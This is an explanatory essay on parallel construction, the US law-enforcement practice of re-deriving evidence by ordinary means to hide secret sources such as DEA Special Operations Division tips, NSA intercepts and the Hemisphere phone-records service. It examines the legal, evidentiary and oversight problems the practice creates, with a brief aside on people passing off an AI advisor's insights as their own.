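# Parallel construction and the concealment of where knowledge came from

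## What parallel construction is

Parallel construction is the practice of finding evidence a second time by ordinary means to hide the secret means by which investigators first found it. The term comes from American law enforcement and became widely known in August 2013, when John Shiffman and Kristina Cooke of Reuters reported on training documents from a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that passed tips from surveillance to police around the country. The unit wanted its name kept out of reports, affidavits and testimony, and it told agents to "recreate" its information by normal investigative techniques. The idea is much older. Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side*, a 2018 investigation that drew on 95 criminal cases and 24 interviews, quotes a 1983 government paper that proposed helping drug agencies develop evidence independently to build a "firebreak" between the court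 case and the intelligence behind it.

Human Rights Watch counts as parallel construction any deliberate effort by a US government body, in a criminal investigation or prosecution, to hide where evidence truly came from by creating another explanation of how the authorities found it. Babazadeh (2018), in *Concealing Evidence*, a law journal article, divides the practice into the act of hiding the original source and the act of creating a separate, lawful-looking path to the same evidence. For following a case through, it helps to keep three parts in view:

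- the original source, which is the secret means by which someone first obtained the knowledge, such as a wiretap or an informant;
- the second route, which is the ordinary means by which investigators find the same thing again;
- the account given to outsiders (the defendant, the judge, sometimes even the prosecutor), in which the story begins at the second route.

If any one of these elements is missing, the result is something more familiar. Police who receive a tip, confirm it themselves and say so in court have corroborated a tip. Police who hide a wiretap behind an invented informant, and never find the evidence a second way, have simply lied. A second route with no secret behind it is ordinary police work, and people who use parallel construction want their second route to look like that.

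### A van on Interstate 95

Nathaniel Burney, a former state narcotics prosecutor in Manhattan, gave a clear example in a blog post that Human Rights Watch quotes. Suppose the police learn from a source they cannot use in court that a blue van with certain Florida plates will drive up Interstate 95 this weekend, loaded with heroin in hidden compartments. They follow the van in a series of unmarked cars and wait for the driver to commit a moving violation. Burney thought even a careful driver would very likely commit one, since hardly anyone drives far without doing so.

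The violation gives the police a lawful reason to pull the van over. They then bring out a drug-sniffing dog. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but US courts do not count a dog's sniff of a vehicle as a search, so the police need no warrant for it. If the dog signals drugs, the police have grounds to open the van, where they find the heroin. Burney wrote that by that point the original reason for following the van is "not only unnecessary but irrelevant."

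In this example, the original source is whatever secret intelligence revealed the shipment. The tip is the part of that knowledge that reaches the police without its source, and it might be only a plate number, a road and a weekend. The second route is the traffic violation, the stop, the dog and the search. The account in the police report could be that an officer saw a van change lanes without signalling, stopped it, and had a dog walk around it. That account is true, but a reader could not tell from it that several unmarked cars had been following the van for an hour, or why.

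Burney's example of the van is hypothetical, and Human Rights Watch, which tried and failed to arrange an interview, used the post mainly to corroborate other evidence, which is plentiful. A dozen current or former federal agents told Shiffman and Cooke that they had used parallel construction, and one described nearly the same procedure, with a truck stop in place of the highway. Police call this kind of traffic stop a whisper stop. UNC School of Government's *Shhhh! Whisper Stops and U.S. v. Bowman* explains that one agency passes information to local officers, who then find their own reason to stop the car and do not rely on the tip to justify it.

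The same pattern also works for searching a home. In Babazadeh's example, intelligence officers read a man's emails and learn that he keeps drugs in his kitchen cabinet. They tell the DEA, which sends officers to patrol the neighbourhood. The officers see people coming and going from his house with suspicious packages. They use these sightings to get a search warrant and find the drugs in the cabinet, as expected. A magistrate signed the warrant and the officers did see the packages, but they would probably never have watched the house without the emails.

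### What the law would otherwise bring out

Three rules of American criminal procedure explain the use of parallel construction. Under the exclusionary rule, judges normally refuse to admit evidence that the government obtained directly or indirectly through illegal conduct. During discovery, each side must give the other relevant material. The Supreme Court also held in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, whether or not they plan to use it.

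In the van case, if the intelligence came from an illegal wiretap, the defence could ask the judge to exclude the heroin. If a caller on that wiretap said the driver did not know what was in the walls of the van, the prosecution would have to disclose that remark to the defence. But a defence lawyer or prosecutor who believes the case began with a lane change has no reason to ask whether there was a wiretap.

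The hidden source is not always illegal. Human Rights Watch's definition covers concealing a human informant's tip or a court-approved wiretap. An agency may want to keep an informant alive, or to keep using a wiretap that its targets don't suspect. Babazadeh lists less sympathetic motives alongside protecting methods, such as preventing defendants from challenging a technique they have never heard of, avoiding public objections, and leaving the agency's own lawyers to decide whether the technique is constitutional. A well-made second route is hard to detect, and from outside it looks the same whatever the motive. In *Interview When US Government Hides Evidence* (2018), Human Rights Watch's researcher compared the practice to ripping up a floor, hiding something underneath and laying a new floor on top.

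### Keeping a secret, leaving it out, and lying about it

Arguments about parallel construction often run together three acts that differ a good deal in what the judge gets to know.

An agency can protect a source and still tell the judge about it. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to allow this. According to the Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*, the government can make its case to the judge in private, without the defence present. The judge may then let it delete classified items from what the defendant receives, substitute a summary, or admit the facts that the classified material would tend to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* explains that when the two sides dispute the use of classified information at trial, the judge must give written reasons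 for the ruling on each item. In the van case, the driver might never learn whose phone the government had tapped, but the judge would know about the tap and could decide whether the driver needed to hear about it.

An agency can instead find the evidence again and leave out the first finding. This is the core of parallel construction, and nobody has to say anything false to do it. The police report on the van, for example, begins with the lane change and omits the earlier finding.

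Someone can also give a cover story, a false account of how the investigation began. A federal prosecutor told Shiffman and Cooke about a Florida drug case in which a DEA agent said that the investigation had begun with an informant. When the prosecutor pressed for details, a DEA supervisor admitted that the tip had come from an intercept by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The prosecutor lost confidence in the investigation and never filed charges. A senior DEA official defended parallel construction in general but told a reporter that the agent should not have misled the prosecutor, distinguishing silence about a source from lying about it.

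Prosecutor S. Waqar Hasib made the same distinction in December 2013, at a public hearing in the California drug case *United States v. Lara*. He told Judge Elizabeth Laporte that it would be a problem if an affidavit named a source of information other than the real one, but that he had no concern at all if the government used one technique and then another "to re-create what they found the first time." Laporte agreed that the situations were different but had concerns about the second. She could accept the government citing one informant to shield another if both were valid sources. She was troubled by a lawful search that took place only because police had learned what to look for from an earlier, illegal search, and more troubled if the purpose was to hide the illegal search from the court.

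Laporte's distinction, which depends on what the omission hides, seems better than Hasib's, which depends on whether anyone has said something false. But a judge can apply Laporte's only if she knows about the earlier search. When an agency leaves that search out, its own lawyers have already decided that it did not matter. Courts have tests for whether a second route to the evidence counts as legally independent, but a judge cannot use them to check the lawyers' decision if she never hears of the search.

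In practice, it is also hard to stay silent about a tip without lying about it. An officer can leave the tip out of a written report, but on the witness stand a defence lawyer can ask him what drew his attention to the van. He must then disclose the tip, refuse to answer, or say something untrue.

### True evidence with a false history

The best argument for the police is that the heroin in the van is still heroin, whether or not a wiretap led them to it. The Supreme Court said something close to this in 1938 in *Scher v. United States*, a case about a tip and some untaxed whiskey. The Court reasoned that the legality of the officers' actions depended on what they saw and heard for themselves, and that the defendant had no right to learn who had tipped them off. DEA training materials cite the case, but Babazadeh argues that it doesn't support as much as the agency claims.

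Evidence can be true even when its stated origin is false. The false origin matters to a judge ruling on legality, because the exclusionary rule concerns how the government obtained the evidence. It can matter just as much to someone who cares only about whether the defendant committed the crime, depending on the kind of evidence. Drugs in a van are about the easiest kind to assess without knowing how the police really learned of them.

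Human Rights Watch gives a harder example. Police pick out a robbery suspect by running a shop's security video through a new and flawed face recognition program. To avoid revealing the program, they send an informant to talk to him, then write up the case as though it began with that conversation. Suppose one man in 100,000 looks as much like the robber as this suspect does. If police had really found him through the conversation and then noticed the resemblance, it would be strong evidence, because chance would rarely produce it. But if the software picked him from ten million photographs, about a hundred men in that collection would look equally like the robber, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that he did it. The video and the face are the same in both cases, but a jury that hears the false history will give the resemblance far too much weight. A defence lawyer who hears it will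 not think to ask how often the program errs, or whether it errs more for people of the defendant's ethnic group.

Concealing a source also conceals how often it is wrong. One agent estimated to Shiffman and Cooke that the DEA unit's tips were 60 percent accurate, and an official said the agency did not track what became of tips once agents in the field had them. A stop that turns up nothing produces no defendant and no hearing, so judges see mostly the tips that proved correct, each presented as the result of an officer's luck or observation. They cannot estimate how many other drivers were stopped and found to be carrying nothing. Shiffman and Cooke note that the true origin of a case can also reveal entrapment, a simple mistake, or a witness with a grudge.

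### The comparison with laundering money

Finn Selander, a DEA agent from 1991 to 2008, told Shiffman and Cooke that parallel construction was "just like laundering money - you work it backwards to make it clean." The comparison is apt because launderers and agents both start with a result and construct a history for it that outsiders will accept. A launderer with cash he cannot explain builds a business that could have earned it, much as an agent who cannot explain how he knows about a van arranges a traffic stop that could have found it.

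Parallel construction differs from money laundering in that the hidden history can affect the value of what is passed on. A dollar from a drug sale buys as much as a dollar from a laundromat, so a shopkeeper who takes it loses nothing by not knowing which it is. The weight of evidence, however, can depend on its provenance, the true history of how someone came by it. The jury in the robbery case has a false record of that history, so it may give the evidence the wrong weight.

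In another respect the comparison is unfair to the police. A launderer's invoices record sales that never happened, but the traffic stop and the dog's reaction were real, and another officer could have repeated the search and found the same heroin. A good second route adds evidence of its own, sometimes enough that the original source isn't needed to judge guilt, as Burney said of the van.

### From secret tips to machine advice

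None of the three parts requires a police force. The original source could be an AI advisor, meaning an AI system that answers questions and gives advice while people act. A chemist whose advisor names a promising compound can make it, test it, and publish the test. The experiment is then the second route, and the account given to outsiders is that the chemist had a good idea. The chemist, like the officers behind the van, knew where to look before having any reason that could go in the report.

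The van and robbery cases suggest that someone with a superhuman AI advisor could keep presenting some kinds of its insights as ordinary human discoveries more easily than others. A mathematical proof is like the heroin in the van, because anyone competent can check it, and it is equally sound whether a person or a machine produced it. A forecast, or a hunch about which of a thousand compounds to try, is more like the face on the robbery video. Until events confirm it, its credibility depends largely on who or what produced it and how often that source has been wrong.

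## How secret tips reached investigators without their source

In American drug cases, the DEA's Special Operations Division (SOD) did much of the work of passing tips to police, such as which van to follow, without revealing where they came from. Reuters' *US directs agents to cover up program used to investigate Americans* (Shiffman and Cooke, 2013) describes the unit, which the DEA created in 1994 to combat Latin American drug cartels. By 2013 its staff had grown from several dozen to several hundred, and it had about two dozen partner agencies, including the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A senior official's LinkedIn page listed its budget as $125 million.

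The unit's existence was no secret. The emptywheel blog post *About the Reuters DEA Special Operations Division Story* pointed out that a DEA history on the Justice Department's website gave the year the unit was founded and the town, Newington, Virginia. The DEA also spoke openly about the unit's part in big cases, such as the 2008 sting in Thailand against the Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout, but not about what agents did with the unit's tips when a case went to court.

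### Keeping intelligence out of the courtroom

In *The History of the Special Operations Division (SOD)* (2015), the DEA Museum's transcript of a public panel, four men who had set up or run the unit recalled two problems from the early 1990s. DEA agents in New York were tapping Colombian traffickers' phones and producing leads for other offices, but few of those offices followed them up. The intelligence agencies also held information about traffickers that nobody used, because restrictions called "the wall" kept intelligence officers from talking to criminal investigators.

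John Wallace, a Justice Department lawyer who worked on the legal arrangements, said the planners wanted no intelligence material "caught up in a criminal discovery process" and no CIA officers on the witness stand. He said they also had to fully respect defendants' discovery rights, and he conceded that some of their solutions were "less than perfect." These aims conflicted because a defendant who receives everything that bears on his case must also receive any intelligence that does. Obtaining the evidence by a second route gave the government a way to argue that the intelligence had no bearing on the case and could stay out of court.

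The unit also refused credit for arrests. Michael Horn, its first head, recalled its mantra as "SOD takes no credit." He explained that the heads of the DEA's field offices resented interference from headquarters and became easier to work with once they could announce the arrests themselves. In one early case, Los Angeles agents who were following a large cocaine shipment across the country asked their New York colleagues to make the arrests and take the credit, and the New Yorkers suspected a trick. The policy must also have helped hide sources, although Horn did not present it as a way to do so. An office that had just announced a big seizure as its own work had little reason to mention where the lead came from.

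### What happened to a tip

A tip could begin with an NSA intercept abroad, an informant, a foreign police force, a court-ordered wiretap in another American case, or a telephone record. The unit's database for telephone records, DICE, held about 1 billion entries. DEA officials told Shiffman and Cooke that most were phone logs and internet data the agency had gathered legally through subpoenas, arrests and search warrants, and that it deleted them after about a year. About 10,000 federal, state and local officers could search the database. Joseph Keefe, a former head of the unit, told the DEA Museum audience that agencies contributed numbers, not names. If two offices were looking at the same number, they learned that they needed to talk to each other. One official said DICE had recently linked a major East Coast drug case to a man caught trying to smuggle $100,000 over the southwest border.

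Intercepts were more sensitive because eavesdropping on Americans without a warrant is illegal, so intelligence agencies generally checked a caller's citizenship before passing a tip to the unit. A senior law enforcement official told Shiffman and Cooke that the agencies did "a pretty good job of screening" but that it could be a struggle to know for sure. Nobody who received the tip later could repeat the check. It also covered only the people on the call, who could be foreigners talking about an American. In the Florida case, where an agent invented an informant to hide an NSA intercept, the person under investigation was a US citizen.

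The unit then removed the source. Arthur Rizer, a former federal prosecutor who worked there from 2010 to 2013, told Human Rights Watch that officers were meant to get "just enough" to open a case, but too little to work out the source. He said a tip could be as simple as a white car, an intersection and a time. Burney, the former Manhattan prosecutor, described more detailed tips. The unit might tell him that a suspect belonged to a much larger organization, where its shipments passed through, and that another suspect was looking for a new local dealer. It never told him how it knew, and he wrote that without a source to put on the stand, he could not use the information as even a minor piece of evidence.

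Removing the source therefore protected the wiretap or informant. It also made the tip useless in court, so investigators who wanted a conviction had to find their own evidence, often through a traffic stop.

The last step was to leave the tip out of the record. In a document that Shiffman and Cooke reviewed, the DEA told agents that use of the unit "cannot be revealed or discussed in any investigative function." The document listed investigative reports, affidavits, courtroom testimony and discussions with prosecutors. Defence lawyers may read the reports, magistrates read the affidavits, and judges and juries hear the testimony. Prosecutors are on the same side as the agents, but they must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and the Supreme Court has held that this includes a duty to learn what the police know. A prosecutor who has never heard of a tip can honestly tell a judge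 that there is nothing to disclose.

In a 2013 drug case in Illinois, *United States v. Alexander*, prosecutors told the court they had "no reason to believe" that any evidence came from NSA surveillance or SOD leads. They may well have been right, but if agents had followed the DEA's instructions, the prosecutors would not have known about such a source even if there had been one.

Agents told Shiffman and Cooke that they seldom worried about exposure. Most people charged with drug trafficking plead guilty before trial and never ask to see the evidence. When a case was headed for trial, the government sometimes dropped charges to avoid the risk of exposure.

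### A firebreak in the evidence

A senior DEA official defended parallel construction to Reuters as "decades old, a bedrock concept." Declassified papers show that at least the idea dates to the mid-1970s. After revelations about abusive domestic spying, intelligence officials complained of a "sense of prohibition against cooperation" with law enforcement, especially on narcotics. They also feared that defence lawyers' motions would reveal that the government had intercepted communications. In a 1976 paper quoted by Human Rights Watch, they proposed studying whether the government could refuse such motions on the ground that the intercepts were classified and had not been used as evidence.

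In the National Foreign Intelligence Board's *CCPC Study on Intelligence Activities Against Illicit Narcotics Trafficking* (1977), a committee of officials went further and recommended giving the Customs Service information from sensitive sources, "without revealing how and where the sensitive information was obtained," for operations likely to take drugs off the market. The committee noted that Customs officers who followed their standard search and seizure practices did not need to identify a source. People expect bag searches at a border, so an officer who searched a suitcase because of a tip would have little to explain.

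But under this early scheme, a government lawyer who had to answer to a judge would have known that a secret source existed. Customs had to warn the DEA before using such information, so that the DEA could discuss with the Justice Department whether to prosecute at all. The committee also wanted agencies to keep complete and accurate records of what they gave to law enforcement. The stated purpose was to help the Justice Department argue against disclosing sources to the defence. Under the instructions that Reuters found in 2013, agents were to hide the existence of a secret source from the prosecutor too.

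The "firebreak" proposal came six years later. The Critical Intelligence Problems Committee (CIPC) had a narcotics working group of 17 members, and in September 1983 a panel began to study how drug agencies should use classified information. Its terms of reference, which Human Rights Watch quotes, contained the proposal. A firebreak in a forest is a strip of cleared ground that a fire cannot cross. In a criminal case, the defence works backwards from the evidence, asking how the police obtained each item. If the police have gathered their own evidence, the defence's questions stop there and never reach the intelligence.

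The panel's final report, CIPC (1984), explains why this was attractive. The panel thought the government could probably withhold lawfully collected intelligence that was irrelevant to the defence. Harder problems arose when the prosecution needed the intelligence, for example to prove a conspiracy or to convince a judge there was probable cause for a warrant. If the police had independent evidence, the prosecution would not need the intelligence for either purpose.

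The panel did not formally propose a firebreak, however, in the part of its report that the CIA has released, but the section on indirect compromise of sources is blank in that release. Its acting chairman wrote that events had overtaken much of the work, and he submitted the report "without specific recommendations." Officials were still arguing about the problem in 1986, when the Justice Department and the CIA disagreed over whether a wiretap in Mexico could serve as evidence in a drug case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA, DEA Reportedly at Odds on Use of Mexico Wiretap Information*. Nobody seems to have had a settled procedure yet, although Human Rights Watch found court opinions about traffic stops in 1985 that may have served the same purpose. The papers therefore support the DEA official's claim about the age of the concept, but they don't show that anyone outside the agencies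 had approved it.

### What the DEA taught

By 2007 the DEA was teaching the practice by name. After the Reuters report, the journalist C.J. Ciaramella, in *DEA policies on "parallel construction"*, requested the agency's training materials under the Freedom of Information Act, and the DEA released them. In one set of notes that Human Rights Watch quotes, a trainer observes that soldiers who locate Osama bin Laden's satellite phone can fire a missile at him without a court's permission, whereas DEA agents had to prove their case to a jury. "No hiding here," the trainer wrote, and added in the next sentence that agents also had to protect sources and methods.

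In the 2007 presentation, trainers stated the purpose more openly, writing that parallel construction "can shield information that might otherwise be discoverable" when an intelligence agency and the police have focused on the same people. In another paper, they paired it with the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets a judge review secrets in private, and with a "Taint Review Team," normally a group of lawyers who screen sensitive material before the trial prosecutors see it.

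Under that version, a judge could still learn about the original source. But that is hard to reconcile with the order to keep the SOD out of discussions with prosecutors, because a prosecutor can't ask for a private hearing about material he doesn't know exists. Perhaps the DEA expected its own lawyers to handle the difficult cases before trial, but an agent who followed the order Reuters found would have given the prosecutor no sign that a case was difficult.

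### The same instruction in other agencies

From 2003, a special FBI team passed information from Stellar Wind, a secret NSA surveillance program, to colleagues elsewhere in the Bureau. According to a 2009 report by government inspectors general, cited by Human Rights Watch, the team did not tell them that the information came from the NSA or how the NSA had acquired it. The team did tell them that they could not use it in any court proceeding. This arrangement closely resembled the SOD's but operated within one agency, so one FBI agent might have known where a tip came from while another working on the same suspect did not.

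An IRS manual for tax agents described the practice for two years, Shiffman and Ingram (2013) reported in *IRS manual detailed DEA's use of hidden intel evidence*. The entry was 350 words long, according to a passage from their report quoted in Techdirt's *IRS Also Secretly Got Intelligence Info And Was Told To Launder It* (2013). In it, the IRS told agents to omit any reference to the SOD's tips, especially from affidavits, court proceedings and investigative files. The agency posted the entry online in 2005 and 2006, removed it in early 2007, and would not tell Reuters why. According to Human Rights Watch, the IRS also suggested in the manual that agents find the information again through subpoenas for domestic call records, requests for foreign ones, and interviews with suspects.

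The FBI used non-disclosure agreements to keep cell-site simulators secret. These devices imitate a phone tower so that nearby mobile phones connect to them and reveal data. Police departments that wanted to use one had to sign an agreement directing them to use "additional and independent investigative means and methods" so that the device would not come up in court. Police in Baltimore used simulators to investigate offences as minor as phone theft and harassment.

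The Baltimore officers knew the original source because they were operating it. They had promised not to reveal it, but a defence lawyer could try to make them break that promise by questioning them under oath. An officer who had been told only about a white car and an intersection by the SOD could answer the same questions truthfully and reveal almost nothing. Keeping officers ignorant is much safer for the agency with the secret than relying on a promise, but it means the officers have to act on information they can't judge.

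### Working without the source

The Florida prosecutor objected to the DEA agent misleading him, not to the wiretap itself. "Lying about where the information came from is a bad start," he told Shiffman and Cooke, because it leads to problems with discovery and candor to the court. In court, he would have had to repeat the agent's story about an informant.

Hiding the source also made it harder for agents to judge how reliable a tip was. One agent estimated that 60 percent of the unit's tips were accurate, though it is unclear what counted as accurate. Suppose the estimate was right, and that half the tips came from wiretaps and were correct 90 percent of the time, while the other half came from informants and were correct 30 percent of the time. An agent who knew the source would act on a wiretap tip at once and check an informant's tip before stopping anyone. Without the source, the agent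 would have only a car, an intersection and a time, and would have to treat every tip as 60 percent likely to be correct. The agent also couldn't tell whether two tips about the same car confirmed each other or both came from a single phone call passed on by two agencies.

The people who sent the tips could not easily tell which ones had worked either, because the DEA did not track the results. The National Foreign Intelligence Board study had identified this weakness in 1977. Its committee found that intelligence agencies could not improve their narcotics reports without systematic comments from the people who used them, and it asked the DEA, Customs and the CIA to set up a procedure for collecting those comments. A record of which tips had worked would have been just as useful in 2013, but it would also have listed cases that began with the SOD, and defence lawyers would have wanted that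 list.

### The officials' defence

The unit's defenders made three arguments to reporters and researchers. The most practical was that it caught traffickers. Derek Maltz, a former head of the unit, told Human Rights Watch that Colombian cartels had operatives in many American cities, so no single field office could see the whole network. He said someone had to "put together the pieces of the puzzle." Agents told Shiffman and Cooke that tips had helped them catch smugglers who might otherwise have escaped. One recently retired agent called the system "an amazing tool" and said, "Our big fear was that it wouldn't stay secret."

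Officials also argued that secrecy protected sources and methods. That argument clearly holds for a live wiretap or an informant in danger, but it is a weaker reason for agents to hide a source from a prosecutor. Robert Spelke, who spent seven years as a senior DEA lawyer before becoming a defence lawyer, accepted that some sources were classified but saw few reasons to conceal unclassified evidence at trial.

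The third argument is that everything was legal. Two senior DEA officials told Reuters that recreating an investigative trail was lawful and that agents did it almost daily. Maltz said the unit's staff "try to do the right thing 100 percent of the time." Rizer remembered that part of the unit's work was nicknamed "the Dark Side" and that people who left received Darth Vader keychains, but he called this tongue-in-cheek and said the work was "not as sinister as people think." He recalled that people took great care not to break the law. He thought the public should worry about how much surveillance the law allows.

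Rizer may well have described accurately what he saw, but critics complain that nobody outside the government could check. Lawrence Lustberg, a New Jersey defence lawyer, told Shiffman and Cooke that the program skirted the established procedures by which judges privately examine sensitive information and decide whether the defence needs it. DEA officials said they had reviewed the process internally, but they would not give Reuters a copy of the latest review. Horn, one of the unit's founders, told the DEA Museum audience that the FBI at first doubted whether the unit was using some of its techniques legally. He said the FBI "kind of changed their mind" when it started to see some success, but success has no bearing on whether a technique is legal.

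Nancy Gertner, a Harvard law professor and former federal judge, could accept special rules for national security but said "ordinary crime is entirely different." It sounded to her as if agents were "phonying up investigations." A former prosecutor interviewed by the Inter Press Service called the practice a "win at all costs mentality."

The two sides also disagree about how common the practice was. Rizer said that prosecutors' use of the unit's tips "was a daily affair," while Robert Litt, formerly the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, told Human Rights Watch he was confident that parallel construction occurred in only a small minority of criminal cases. Both could be right, since American courts handle so many criminal cases that a practice used daily would still affect only a small share.

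On the day the Reuters report appeared, White House press secretary Jay Carney said the Justice Department was looking at some of the issues in the report, according to a Democracy Now! broadcast of his remarks. Four years later, the department declined Human Rights Watch's request for an interview, saying it does not comment on investigative sources and methods.

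## How investigators built a second route to the same evidence

An investigator who receives a tip without its source still needs his own reason to look where the tip points. In the cases that have come to light, that reason was usually too ordinary for anyone to question, such as a driver going a few miles an hour over the speed limit or a routine request for phone records.

### The whisper stop

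In a whisper stop, another agency asks a local officer to stop a vehicle, and the officer follows it until the driver breaks a traffic rule, as happened with the van on Interstate 95. American courts generally accept the violation as grounds for a stop, even if the officer had other reasons for making it. Officers seldom have to wait long for a violation. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, Tau and Burke (2025) quote Joel Babb, a Texas sheriff's deputy, who testified that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for" under the state's traffic code.

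A traffic violation lets the officer stop the car but not search it. To search it, he needs the driver's permission or probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the car contains evidence of a crime. According to the ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group, intimidated drivers often agree to a search, and officers also use "bogus" dog sniffs to obtain probable cause.

The police report can then begin with the violation, though some officers hint at the request. Babb testified that he typically wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge," which acknowledged a tip from another agency without revealing much about it. A defence lawyer who recognised the phrase could ask what the knowledge was, but most readers would probably read it as police jargon.

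If the search finds nothing, the driver leaves with a warning or a ticket. He has no reason to think anyone but the officer was interested in him.

### A search before the search

In *United States v. Grobstein*, the defendant alleged that the authorities had searched secretly before asking for his consent. Suppose an officer opens a traveller's suitcase without a warrant while the owner is away and finds drugs. A judge would normally exclude them. The officer closes the suitcase, waits for the owner, chats with him about his journey and asks to look inside. If the owner agrees, the officer finds the drugs again and can begin his report with the conversation. If the owner refuses, the officer knows that it is worth sending for a dog.

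Here the only secret is the officer's own illegal search. No other agency sent him a tip, so none has a record of one. A defendant who suspects an earlier search usually has only his word against the officer's, unless a camera recorded it or a bystander saw it. That makes the method hard to detect but also makes false allegations easy, so a claim like Grobstein's cannot prove much without other evidence.

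### A staged crash and a fake theft

Agents are sometimes more worried about a suspect's partners than about a court. In *United States v. Alverez-Tejeda*, a 2007 federal appeals court case, DEA agents had learned that a drug ring was using Alverez-Tejeda's car to carry drugs. They had enough evidence to seize the car openly, but doing so would have alerted the rest of the ring.

Agents staged a collision and a theft to take Alverez-Tejeda's car, and everyone involved except him and his girlfriend knew it was staged. At a traffic light, the car in front of his lurched forward and stalled. He braked in time, but the truck behind tapped his bumper. Police officers arrested the truck driver for drunk driving. They had the couple drive to a nearby car park, leave the keys in the car and get into the police cruiser to deal with the formalities. Someone then drove off in the couple's car. The officers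 chased the thief with their sirens on, came back and said he had got away. The agents then got a warrant to search the car and found cocaine and methamphetamine.

Alverez-Tejeda could tell his partners only that a thief had taken the car, and as far as he knew that was true. The agents needed an innocent explanation for the loss of the car, not a second way of finding the drugs, and it only had to last until they were ready to make arrests. Because the judges later heard how the agents had staged the whole episode, the appeals court could weigh the dangers of the trick, and it held that the seizure was reasonable. But a judge who reads an officer's report of a whisper stop usually learns only what happened at the roadside.

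### New subpoenas for phone records already seen

It can be easier for investigators to find the same documents twice than the same drugs. Hemisphere is a service in which a phone company searches its own call records for American law enforcement agencies. Journalists revealed it in 2013 and identified the company as AT&T. The fullest official account is *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG). In the summary of the original version, the inspectors called the service only "Program C," and the DEA and another agency insisted on blacking out much of the rest. The inspectors thought some of these redactions were unjustified. After congressional committees asked about the redactions, the inspectors had the DEA reconsider them and, in March 2025, published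 a version in which they name Hemisphere and describe how it works.

The company holds more than 15 years of records of international and long-distance calls. They show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. To get a report on a target's phone, a DEA agent sends an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that the agency can issue without a judge's approval. A basic report lists the numbers in direct contact with that phone, typically over the past 90 days, and can rank the ten it dialled most often. DEA staff told the inspectors that Hemisphere could provide records in 48 hours, while other phone companies took one to three months.

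Agents had instructions to keep these reports out of official files and court documents. They were to "parallel construct" the information first, for example by sending a new subpoena to the phone company that served the number.

Suppose an informant tells an agent that a dealer uses a certain phone. The agent requests a Hemisphere report, which arrives two days later and shows that the phone has called one number in another city 40 times. He then sends an ordinary subpoena to the dealer's phone company, whose records show the same 40 calls. This gives him a documented reason to subpoena the records of the number in the other city. Anyone who reads the file will find the informant, the dealer's phone, the list of calls and the second phone, in that order, but no mention of Hemisphere. All the documents are genuine, and the agent could have taken every step without Hemisphere, but it would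 have taken him much longer and he might have pursued a different number first.

DOJ OIG found "nothing inherently inappropriate" in this. The inspectors compared it to using conventional methods to confirm a confidential tip, and noted that agents do not have to put all their evidence into a warrant application. Hemisphere also did not capture all of a suspect's calls, so an agent who wanted a complete record had to subpoena the suspect's own phone company anyway. The inspectors' view seems reasonable for the records themselves, since a list of calls is equally accurate whichever subpoena produced it.

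The inspectors added the condition that parallel construction must not prevent prosecutors from working out what they have to disclose to the defence. The DEA said it did not use the technique in this way, and the inspectors did not check, because they considered that beyond the scope of their review. But they were troubled by some of the DEA's training materials for a related program, which had begun with bulk records of calls from the United States to countries the DEA linked to drugs. The agency taught agents that they could not share the program's results with prosecutors, apparently because many prosecutors lacked security clearances. The inspectors saw a tension between this rule and prosecutors' duty to find out what the agents on a case know.

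The inspectors wrote that if disclosing a program would do irreparable harm, the government can ask the judge for a protective order, drop the charges that depend on the program or, in an extreme case, drop the whole prosecution. At their request, the Justice Department agreed to review its use of parallel construction and, in the meantime, to make clear to agents that the practice was no substitute for disclosure.

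The newly released pages also show how loosely the agencies ran Hemisphere. It had no overall manager and no standard written procedures for its regional centres. In a 2008 memorandum, a senior DEA official told staff to upload Hemisphere results to the agency's central store of phone records, but several employees who worked closely with the service had never seen the memorandum. They were more familiar with the training advice to keep the results apart from official data and treat them only as a "pointer." One analyst thought Hemisphere was about 80 percent accurate at identifying relevant numbers, but the inspectors could not confirm this.

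DEA lawyers did not produce a thorough written assessment of whether the agency's use of Hemisphere was legal until January 2013, more than five years after the service began, and it remained a draft. Outsiders were unlikely to examine that question. In discussing the DEA's own collection of call records, the inspectors argued that the deliberate absence of effective review by judges made careful legal work inside the government more important.

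### One surveillance method in place of another

An agent who requests phone records again after getting them through Hemisphere discloses only the second request. Investigators have similarly concealed more intrusive methods. In *State v. Andrews*, a Maryland appeals court found in 2016 that Baltimore police had obtained a court order for a pen register, which records the numbers a phone dials, and had then used a cell-site simulator, which imitates a phone tower, to find a suspect. They had not told the judge who signed the order about the simulator.

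Intelligence warrants allow a similar substitution. Under a US law called Section 702, the NSA collected the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their exchanges with Americans. Suppose the FBI found an American's emails to a foreign suspect in this collection and used them to get a warrant to monitor the American directly. A prosecutor could tell the defendant about the warrant without mentioning the emails. Congress passed the law in 2008, but the Justice Department did not begin telling defendants about evidence derived from Section 702 until October 2013.

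This kind of concealment may be especially effective because the defendant has already received what looks like a frank admission of surveillance. His lawyers will probably focus on challenging the warrant they know about.

### The Border Patrol's suspicious drivers

By 2025 the US Border Patrol was using whisper stops to act on predictions about drivers. Tau and Burke described the system after interviewing eight former officials with direct knowledge of it and dozens of other officials, lawyers and privacy experts, and reviewing thousands of pages of records. Roadside cameras photograph number plates, and software reads each plate and stores it with its location. The agency uses these records to build up what it calls a vehicle's "patterns of life." An algorithm flags vehicles whose origin, destination or route seems suspicious. After a person reviews the flag, agents may ask local police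 to stop the vehicle.

Drivers attracted suspicion by using back roads, driving a rental car or making a short trip to the border region. Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defined a quick turnaround or an odd route. The Border Patrol often hid its cameras in traffic barrels and drums, and it placed one camera in the Phoenix area, more than 120 miles from Mexico. It could also search data from plate readers that belonged to the DEA, local police and private companies. For a time, one of these companies, Flock Safety, gave it access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states.

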